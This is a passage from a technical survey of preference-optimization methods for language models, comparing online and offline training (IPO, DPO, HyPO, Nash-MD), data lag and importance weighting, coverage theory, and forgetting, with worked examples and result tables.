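This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by a win rate against whoever wrote the dataset. Online, the policy writes both responses, so $\pi$ takes the place of $\mu$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y\succ\pi)/\beta}$$

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy satisfying this equation is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy and is scored by that policy's win rate against the other player's, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. At the equilibrium, neither player can raise their score by changing only their own policy.

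The difference matters most when preferences are circular. Suppose the judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. The reference policy chooses each response a third of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the responses in the dataset are 80% B, 10% A and 10% C. Against a response drawn at random from the dataset, A wins 78% of the time, B 50% and C 22%. Offline IPO's optimal policy therefore answers A about 94% of the time, and always answering C would beat it about 85% of the time. Online IPO's optimal policy chooses each response a third of the time, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

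The equivalence also holds for the individual training steps. Take two responses $y$ and $y'$, let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$, and average the IPO loss over the two possible verdicts:

$$p\Big(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + (1-p)\Big(\rho+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \rho^2 - \frac{(2p-1)\,\rho}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference for $y$ minus the same log-ratio for $y'$. Differentiate, and average over pairs that the policy writes. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ flips the signs of both $\rho$ and $2p-1$, so the two halves of the gradient are equal. The average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero, which removes the remaining cross terms. This leaves

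$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\frac{4}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(p(y\succ\pi)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, where the reward is the policy's win rate against itself, which makes it self-play. Offline IPO is not self-play, because the step that removes the cross terms needs responses from the current policy.

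Calandriello and colleagues show that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, as it is of offline DPO. Training online therefore doesn't change the target and may only make it easier to reach.

In summarization experiments, a 770-million-parameter policy trained with online IPO won about 61% of comparisons against each of online DPO and online SLiC, and performed as well as IPO-MD. The online versions also easily beat the offline ones, but the researchers acknowledge that their setting strongly favours online methods, because the starting model could already write good summaries for the judge to reward.

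### Changing only the source of the pairs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training more fairly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss and the same starting policy for both, and plotted quality against KL divergence.

The experiment used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on human comparisons, to stand in for people. This model relabelled all the training pairs, and the offline policy trained on them directly. For the online runs, a 770-million-parameter proxy model learned from the same pairs, then judged new pairs that the policy generated. For the final evaluation, the golden model compared each policy with a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

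The models were T5X, an older encoder-decoder design, and most policies had 770 million parameters. The four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat (votes between pairs of chatbot answers).

Overoptimization appeared on all four tasks in both online and offline training. Online training generally gave better quality at the same divergence, and its peak quality was higher on every task. The difference was largest for summarization and helpfulness.

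This gap is more convincing because two features of the design favoured offline training. The researchers tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two run lengths for offline training, but used a single setting for online training, which earlier work had tuned on summarization. The offline policy also learned from the golden model's own labels, while the online policy learned only from the proxy's imitation of them. However, the evaluation prompts came from the training set, so the experiment provides little evidence about new prompts.

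Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

**Data coverage.** An online run trains on responses from many successive versions of the policy, so its advantage may come only from more varied data. To check, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's judgements, and trained a new policy on them offline. When they kept the original order (the replay in the table above), the new run reproduced the online one, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat task, where it came close to the online result. The shuffled dataset contains the same responses and judgements, so coverage alone cannot explain the gap on the other tasks. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The next section covers how much lag a policy can tolerate.

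To test the effect of poor responses in the dataset, the researchers generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting policy, though according to IPO's theory the optimal policy should improve on the policy that generated the data. The theory assumes that the generating policy could produce any response, but in practice the final online policy had narrowed to a small subset of possible responses.

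Poor classification does not seem to explain why offline policies generate worse responses than online ones. A policy can be used as a classifier by treating the response with the higher implicit reward as the preferred one. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy, while the proxy model classified 70–90% of its training pairs correctly. But among offline policies, accuracy on the preference dataset had little relation to win rate, and online policies wrote better responses than offline ones despite scoring below 50% on that dataset.

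An offline policy trains repeatedly on the same distribution of response pairs and can learn to distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones without writing anything like the preferred ones. In these runs, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell under every method, and it fell most in offline training. The online policy trains on responses it is currently likely to write, so each correction affects its actual output.

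A contrastive loss, which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, might itself cause problems on data collected before training. This was tested by replacing IPO with plain imitation of the better response. The gap between online and offline training remained on most tasks but disappeared on chat. With the imitation loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage is a much better explanation here than it was for IPO.

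The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Offline training on shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three tasks tested, which suggests that coverage explains more of the difference in larger models. It is hard to judge from three sizes of T5X whether the remaining gap would close in today's far larger models.

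In a final experiment, the researchers varied which policies wrote the two responses in each pair. When the responses came from two later online policies, they differed sharply in quality, but training on them did not help much. Offline training worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy or a policy close to it.

In the replay experiment, a run with all its judgements stored in advance matched the online run. A judge's verdict on a pair is the same whether it is made during training or a week earlier. Judging during training matters because it is the only practical way to get verdicts on the policy's current responses. Even the replay dataset had to be collected by first doing the online run.

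### The coverage theorem

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study the gap theoretically in *The Importance of Online Data*, comparing what DPO and RLHF can guarantee when the reference policy generates the preference data. They prove the theorem behind Raheja and Pochhi's claim that narrow data should favour PPO.

Their strong condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that for every possible policy $\pi$,

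$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

The reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, because a policy could put all its probability on any one response. Partial coverage is a weaker condition that applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Its constant, $C_{\text{KL}}$, is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

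Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. The guarantees are

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

RLHF needs only partial coverage because it measures the KL penalty on new responses sampled from the policy being trained. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference can raise the reward by at most $2R$. The optimal policy's KL penalty therefore cannot exceed $2R$, so its divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is a log-ratio, which can take any value, and the loss depends only on its values for the recorded responses.

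A small example shows why DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses with probability 0.5 each and never writes a third, and the best policy writes the first two with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A policy with probabilities 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10 has the same ratio between the first two, so its DPO loss is identical. But it writes the third response 10% of the time, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite, and the data contain no evidence about whether that response is good.

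DPO can sometimes find the best response even when it is missing from the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which the second is an even mixture of the features of the first and third. The true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data contain only the first two responses. A learner whose rewards are linear in the features learns that the second response is better than the first by 4.5, and so predicts that the third is better than the second by the same amount. (The paper prints the example's two reward weights in the wrong order, which would make the missing response the worst, so the figures here swap them.)

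If the three responses each start at 33.3% and $\beta$ is 10, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 19.9%, 31.2% and 48.9%. The chosen response in every typical pair becomes less likely. This likelihood displacement is the right outcome here, because the probability moves to a better response.

How well offline training handles responses outside its data depends on whether the model generalizes correctly. In a simulation with 500 responses, where learning about one gave no information about another, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data even though their rewards were random.

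The theorem helps explain how DPO can fail, but it does not predict the size of a gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely must have a probability below $10^{-470}$. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is therefore at least $10^{470}$, which makes the DPO guarantee worthless. The RLHF guarantee needs only partial coverage, but it is not useful in practice either, because its constant can also be exponentially large, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

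### Does coverage explain the gap?

The theorem is consistent with the shuffling experiment, in which offline training had the online run's data and still performed worse, because the two use "coverage" differently. For Tang and colleagues, it means that the dataset contains the same responses as the online run. A standard online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each yields only 128,000 pairs, so the shuffled dataset is far from satisfying the global coverage that the theorem requires.

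The theorem also does not explain that failure. It concerns a policy that has already fitted its data well, and the order of the data does not change which policy fits best. Since order made a large difference, part of the cause must lie in how training proceeds, which Song and colleagues say their analysis leaves out.

The two studies' results agree more closely on the other dataset experiments. Offline training failed on data from the final online policy, which contained excellent responses but few that the starting policy would write. Training worked better on data close to the starting policy. Good responses do not seem to be enough if the data leave out the kind of responses the policy itself produces.

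### New responses without new judgements

Song and colleagues used their theory to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which combines features of online and offline training. It applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset and also samples new responses from the policy, but only to measure and penalize KL divergence from the reference model. The new responses are not judged, so HyPO is offline by the definition used here, even though it generates text throughout training.

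On TL;DR, with Pythia models, HyPO had higher win rates than DPO and stayed closer to the reference:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

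Some of the benefit of online training may therefore come from keeping the model closer to the reference model rather than from judging new responses, but the evidence is only suggestive. HyPO has an extra coefficient to tune, and the comparison is between finished models rather than models at equal KL divergence, so a DPO run with a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stopping point might have narrowed the gap. HyPO's win rate was also lower than those published for PPO on the same task.

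### Where does the extra signal come from?

The main puzzle is that the online policy in Tang and colleagues' experiment had no additional preference data, since its proxy judge learned from the same labelled pairs that the offline policy used. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such as learning to play a video game, acting online provides new information because the game returns true scores. In this experiment, every new judgement was a prediction from old data. Guo and colleagues' results do not raise the same puzzle, because PaLM 2-L added knowledge from outside the preference data.

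One possible explanation is that a separate judge makes better use of the data. The proxy was more accurate than either kind of policy on the pairs that came up during online training, perhaps because it read both responses together, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. The classification tests do not rule this out, because they show that a policy which classifies old pairs better does not write better responses, but do not test whether a more accurate judge improves training. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of judge matters even when all training is online, as online DPO with a learned reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging directly. Another proposed explanation, examined in the section on reward-based and reward-free methods, is that recognizing a good response is easier than writing one.

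But a better judge cannot fully explain the advantage of online training. The shuffled dataset contained every judgement the proxy made in the online run, and the offline policy still could not make full use of them. At least with the IPO loss, a judgement seems to help more when the policy is currently likely to write the responses being judged.

### When new judgements are worth collecting

Online training takes more resources, but theory suggests when offline data should be enough. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) separates learning which response is best from learning the entire optimal policy. When the comparisons are between responses from the reference policy, the expected loss from picking the response with the highest learned reward shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Earlier error bounds for the entire policy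 shrink only in proportion to one over that number. Halving the error therefore takes a fixed number of extra comparisons when picking the best response, but twice as many in total when learning the entire policy.

This result assumes that the learner can represent the true reward exactly and that the best response clearly beats every alternative the reference policy could write. Offline collection looks least promising where those assumptions are weakest, for instance when the reference policy almost never writes the best response, so comparisons rarely include it. Kang also evaluates the reward model's top choice rather than the text the trained policy generates, where Tang and colleagues found their gap.

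Training can combine old pairs with new judgements. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* with a method called HPO, which is unrelated to HyPO. In each round, HPO collects a judgement on a new pair, adds a sample of pairs from the offline dataset, and trains on both with the DPO loss plus a term that encourages unfamiliar responses. They prove that, under a simplified linear model of the task, HPO can need fewer samples than any purely online or purely offline method.

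Another way to save money is to make more use of each judgement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to write plans for alignment experiments, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert judge. The researchers treated training directly on the expert's scores as the upper limit on performance, but considered it too expensive for practical use. Instead, a second copy of Haiku 4.5 did the routine scoring, guided by the expert's written feedback on a limited number of responses.

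## On-policy and off-policy: how far the data lags behind the model

"On-policy" and "off-policy" are the ends of a scale of how closely the training responses match what the policy would currently write. The table runs from the most distant data to the most recent.

| Who wrote the responses | Example |
|---|---|
| Another model | DPO on a public dataset |
| The starting model, once | DPO as first published |
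| The policy at the start of each round | Iterative DPO, where a round is usually a full pass over the prompts |
| The policy a few updates ago | Semi-online DPO; PPO after its first update on a batch |
| The current policy | Online DPO; GRPO with one update per batch |

Researchers define on-policy data differently. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. Gao and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a policy's own responses become off-policy after one update.

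PPO is usually described as on-policy, but it is rarely in the last row. Developers generate a large batch of responses, split it into mini-batches, and update the policy on each in turn. A batch of 512 prompts split into mini-batches of 64 gives eight updates, and by the last one the responses are seven updates old. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), this is the default way to run reinforcement learning with some lag, and Qwen3's developers used it.

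### Importance weights

Reinforcement learning maximizes an average over the current policy's responses. If an older policy $\mu$ wrote them, the average is over the wrong distribution. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each response's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

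The equation is exact as long as $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi$ can. With a limited number of responses, though, the estimate can be very poor, because a response's weight is the product of its token ratios and small differences compound. Suppose a batch contains four responses, and the current policy gives every token in them a slightly higher or lower probability than the old policy did:

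| Change per token | Weight at 10 tokens | Weight at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 1.22 | 19,957 |
| +1% | 1.10 | 145 |
| −1% | 0.90 | 0.0066 |
| −2% | 0.82 | 0.00004 |
| **Effective sample size** | **3.90** | **1.01** |

The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative as the weighted batch. It is almost four when responses are 10 tokens long, but at 500 tokens one response determines nearly the whole update.

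Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found this problem in training on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, where falls in the effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce the noise. This kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

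PPO avoids the product by weighting each token separately. A ratio of 1.02 is well inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, however long the response is. But each token's weight ignores that the old policy also wrote all the tokens before it, so the correction is accurate only while the two policies are close. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also point out that the standard argument for weighting tokens separately assumes each token has its own advantage, while GRPO gives a whole response a single advantage. They therefore ran GRPO only with fresh responses.

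DPO uses no importance weights because its loss only measures how well the model predicts which of two given responses is better. With unlimited data and full coverage, the same policy would minimize the loss regardless of where the responses came from.

### Why developers accept some lag

Generating text takes a large share of the time in online training, and the best software for generation differs from the best software for training. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a seven-billion-parameter model generated text 12 times faster with vLLM than with a popular training library. If the two programs run on separate processors and take turns, one set of processors is always idle. Asynchronous training keeps both sets busy by generating the next batch while the policy trains on the previous one, so the data is at least one update behind the policy.

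Long answers add to the delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that one slow answer can hold up a whole batch when training reasoning models. GRPO also has to wait for every response in a group before it can compute any advantages, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this wait adds lag in asynchronous training.

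Asynchronous training can still be on-policy. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that generates data and trains at the same time while remaining strictly on-policy.

### What happens as the data gets older

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied the lag while keeping the loss the same. Each PPO update used 64 responses, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time, so larger batches meant older data. The tasks had artificial rewards based on response length, so the researchers could measure true quality exactly, but PPO trained on a reward model learned from preference pairs.

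When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher data led to faster learning and better final results. When it favoured responses of about average length, lag made little difference. Fresh data helped most when the preference dataset also differed sharply from what the starting model would write. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the AlpacaFarm preference dataset, fresher data again led to higher rewards with two other algorithms.

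Tajwar and colleagues separated this kind of lag from reuse, where the policy makes several updates on the same responses. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one. Imitating the best of several responses improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more. They attribute this to PPO's clipping, which removes responses whose probabilities have changed too much, while imitation keeps training the policy back towards its older version. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that, in their smaller models, two or three updates per batch gave a higher win rate from the same number of responses, but the models moved further from their starting point to reach a given win rate.

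Tajwar and colleagues also tested the effect of lowering the probability of bad responses, which DPO does and imitation of chosen responses does not. With both methods offline, DPO did much better than imitation when the best responses were unlikely under the starting model, and about the same when they were likely. In a toy problem, adding a term that lowers the probability of bad responses to an imitation loss closed most of its gap with IPO. On the short-response tasks, the benefits of this term and of fresh responses added up, and DPO with fresh responses learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO, PPO, or imitation with fresh responses.

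### Which losses tolerate lag

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested much longer lags on the TL;DR summarization task. A 410-million-parameter Pythia policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64. Every run used about 131,000 responses in total, and a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human judges.

PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, though $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. However, all the runs lay on roughly the same curve when win rate was plotted against divergence from the starting model. PPO learned more slowly from older data but didn't diverge more to reach a given win rate, so a longer run might have made up some of the difference.

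PPO was the best method with entirely fresh data, but online DPO was much more tolerant of lag. At $N=4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate at a lower divergence than the others, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Generating two responses per prompt and imitating the better one was much less robust to lag, which suggests that DPO benefits from contrasting the two responses, not just from having both. The methods shared most of their hyperparameters, so tuning each one separately might have changed the size of these differences.

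Larger policies were also more robust to off-policy data. At 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO with $N=64$ came close to the best result, whereas the 410-million-parameter policy fell well short at $N=16$ and $N=32$. Making the reward model larger did not have this effect.

At a lag of one update, the cost almost disappears. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous training on a chat task with Llama 3.1 8B and on GSM8K with Rho-1B, a one-billion-parameter model:

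| Task and method | Before | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, online DPO | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Chat win rate, PPO | 31.8% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K accuracy, online DPO | 40.3% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Asynchronous training on GSM8K took 129 minutes instead of 218. For online DPO on the chat task, the paper gives two sets of timings, one showing a 28% saving and the other 38%.

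### From offline to online DPO in steps

Lanchantin and colleagues varied lag in DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses generated by a copy of the policy, which they replaced with the current version every $s$ updates. Setting $s=1$ gives online DPO, while never replacing the copy gives offline DPO on the starting model's responses. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to real users' chat prompts. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

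| Method | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

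On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates ($s=100$) was as good as refreshing them after every update. On chat, $s=10$ came close to online DPO on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard, and $s=100$ was too unstable to use. One pass through the 1,000 chat prompts took only 32 updates, so $s=100$ would have meant training on the same responses about three times. The number of updates is therefore a crude measure of lag. The results presumably depend on how far the policy has moved since it generated the responses, which depends on the learning rate and how often the data repeats, as well as the number of updates.

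This is better evidence about lag than Guo and colleagues' comparison, because every DPO run used the same loss and the same source of judgements. The reference policy may have differed, though, since some runs refreshed it when they refreshed the generator. On mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference policy tended to collapse into very short responses.

Offline data seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for likelihood displacement. The log-probability of chosen responses fell in Tang and colleagues' online runs, though it did not fall much in Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO raised it in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from models of differing ability, but lowered it in the small Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm. They suspect that the similarity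 of the two responses and the size of the model both matter.

The acceptable lag also depends on the rest of the training system. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the generating model is refreshed every one to four updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that a maximum lag of eight worked best in a system that sends new weights to the generators even mid-response.

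Other researchers have designed losses for old data. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports faster training and better results than online DPO and a GRPO variant, on tasks that include preference tuning. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding with fewer samples. Since a loss designed for old data can make up for the lag, knowing whether a method is on-policy is not enough to predict how well it will perform.

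### When another model's responses work better

In most of these experiments, the older data came from an earlier version of the same policy. Another model's responses may also contain things that the policy would never have written at any stage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that this can be an advantage.

Each model went through two rounds of DPO training. In each round, the pairs consisted either of UltraFeedback responses, which other models wrote, or of responses from the policy as it stood at the start of the round. The preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

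| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round: others' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round: own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

The important result is Zephyr's. It started as a fine-tuned model with no preference training, and did best with others' responses in the first round and its own in the second. Llama-3 did best with its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did slightly better with others' responses throughout, but most of those differences are only a point or two near the bottom of the scale.

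Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. A model that rarely writes good responses first needs varied examples. Once it writes some good ones, it benefits more from high-quality responses. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own responses and 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round after UltraFeedback, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. These results fit the proposal, though the datasets probably differ in more than variety and quality.

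This need not contradict Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh responses help most when the best responses are unlikely under the starting model. Their tests of lag compared newer responses from the policy with older ones, and the older data did not include a stronger model's responses. A policy can gradually learn to write shorter answers because some of its answers are already shorter than others. But if it almost never writes a good answer, more sampling gives the judge few good answers to reward, and another model can supply them.

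A practical way to choose the data source is to have the judge compare the policy's responses with the dataset's before training, then use whichever source wins more often. The policy's own responses won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better source for each model in the first round. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two sources.) After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own responses became the better source. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when its share was 58% but UltraFeedback still helped more.

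Training first on other models' responses can also fail. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC, Llama-3's score rose to 28.9% after a round on UltraFeedback, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own responses.

### Does fresh data reduce forgetting?

The freshness of the data may also affect how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and retaining performance on the benchmarks. GRPO, run without a KL penalty, learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting.

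They then compared four objectives on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler algorithm that learns only from correct answers used the policy's own responses and caused little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and a version of SimPO used responses from other sources and caused more. SimPO trains the model to make incorrect responses less likely and the simpler algorithm does not, so this does not explain the difference in forgetting.

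Their explanation is that training on a policy's own responses keeps it close to where it started. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives a new distribution of 75% A and 25% B, whose KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.4) = 0.92. Fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only B also produces a policy that is always correct, but its divergence from the original is log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

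Across methods, divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting well, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in a small image-classification experiment and 0.71 in the language models. This divergence is averaged over the starting model's responses, the reverse of the one in the RLHF objective. Fresh data is only one way to keep it small. Models given supervised fine-tuning on responses from another model, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, forgot no more than models trained with reinforcement learning directly.

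Chen, Razin and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), using Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. GRPO forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, and removing its KL penalty usually made little difference. They also tested intermediate degrees of lag. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct responses from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it.

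Both studies mainly compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about differences between preference methods. Shenfeld and colleagues' SimPO run is an exception, but SimPO differs from GRPO in its loss as well as its data. A direct test would compare forgetting in online and offline DPO at equal performance on the new task.

Training on fresh responses does not by itself prevent forgetting. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model they first trained on mathematics fell from 58.7% to 33.3% after the same kind of chat training. Training on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3%.

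## Reward-based and reward-free: three distinctions under one name

Survey writers usually list PPO as reward-based and DPO as reward-free, although the DPO derivation starts from a reward function. The label is confusing because it runs three questions together:

- Does training use a separate reward model?
- Does the loss treat the policy's own probabilities as a reward?
- Does the method assume that one number per response can explain people's preferences?

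| Method | Separate reward model | Loss treats the policy as a reward | Assumes one number per response explains preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, as used in RLHF | Yes | No | Yes |
| RRHF | Yes | Yes, through average log-probability per token | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes, through the implicit reward | Yes |
| IPO | No | Yes, through the implicit reward | No |
| Nash-MD | No, a preference model compares two responses | No | No |

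RRHF is a supervised method that keeps the reward model. The reward model ranks several responses to a prompt, and a ranking loss trains the policy to give the higher-ranked ones higher probability. Removing reinforcement learning and removing the reward model are therefore separate decisions.

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but its reward still reduces preferences to one number per response, the average win rate. A response has this average even when preferences are inconsistent.

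An offline method does not have to contain an implicit reward. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) propose EXPO, a family of losses without one. They criticize DPO and IPO because both losses depend on the policy only through the margin, which is zero whenever the policy equals the reference. For almost any preference data, moving the margin away from zero lowers the loss, so training changes the policy even on prompts where the reference was already ideal.

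### What a preference cycle rules out

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two percentages imply reward gaps of log 9 and log 1.5, so the judge should prefer A to C about 93% of the time, rather than the actual 30%.

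Raters who are each consistent can still produce a cycle of preferences as a group. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that differences between raters often lead to such cycles.

Training a reward model on a cycle of preferences raises no error and still produces a ranking. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards in the example are 0.14 for A, 0 for C and −0.55 for B. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy for these rewards approaches one that always answers A, which would lose 70% of the time to a policy that always answers C. The ranking also depends on how often people compared each pair. If most comparisons were between A and C, the reward model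 would rank C above A.

The goal of Nash learning, as Raheja and Pochhi define it, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When three responses form a cycle, this policy gives each one a probability proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, the policy gives A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:4, or about 14%, 29% and 57% of the time. Every response wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture. B keeps a substantial share, even though it usually loses to A, because it often beats C.

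Nash-MD approaches such a policy in small steps. The current policy generates one response, and a blend of the current and reference policies generates another. A preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins, and the update makes winning responses more likely. A KL penalty keeps the result closer to the reference policy, so Nash-MD reaches the 1:2:4 mixture only in the limit of a very weak penalty.

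### When the two routes lead to the same policy

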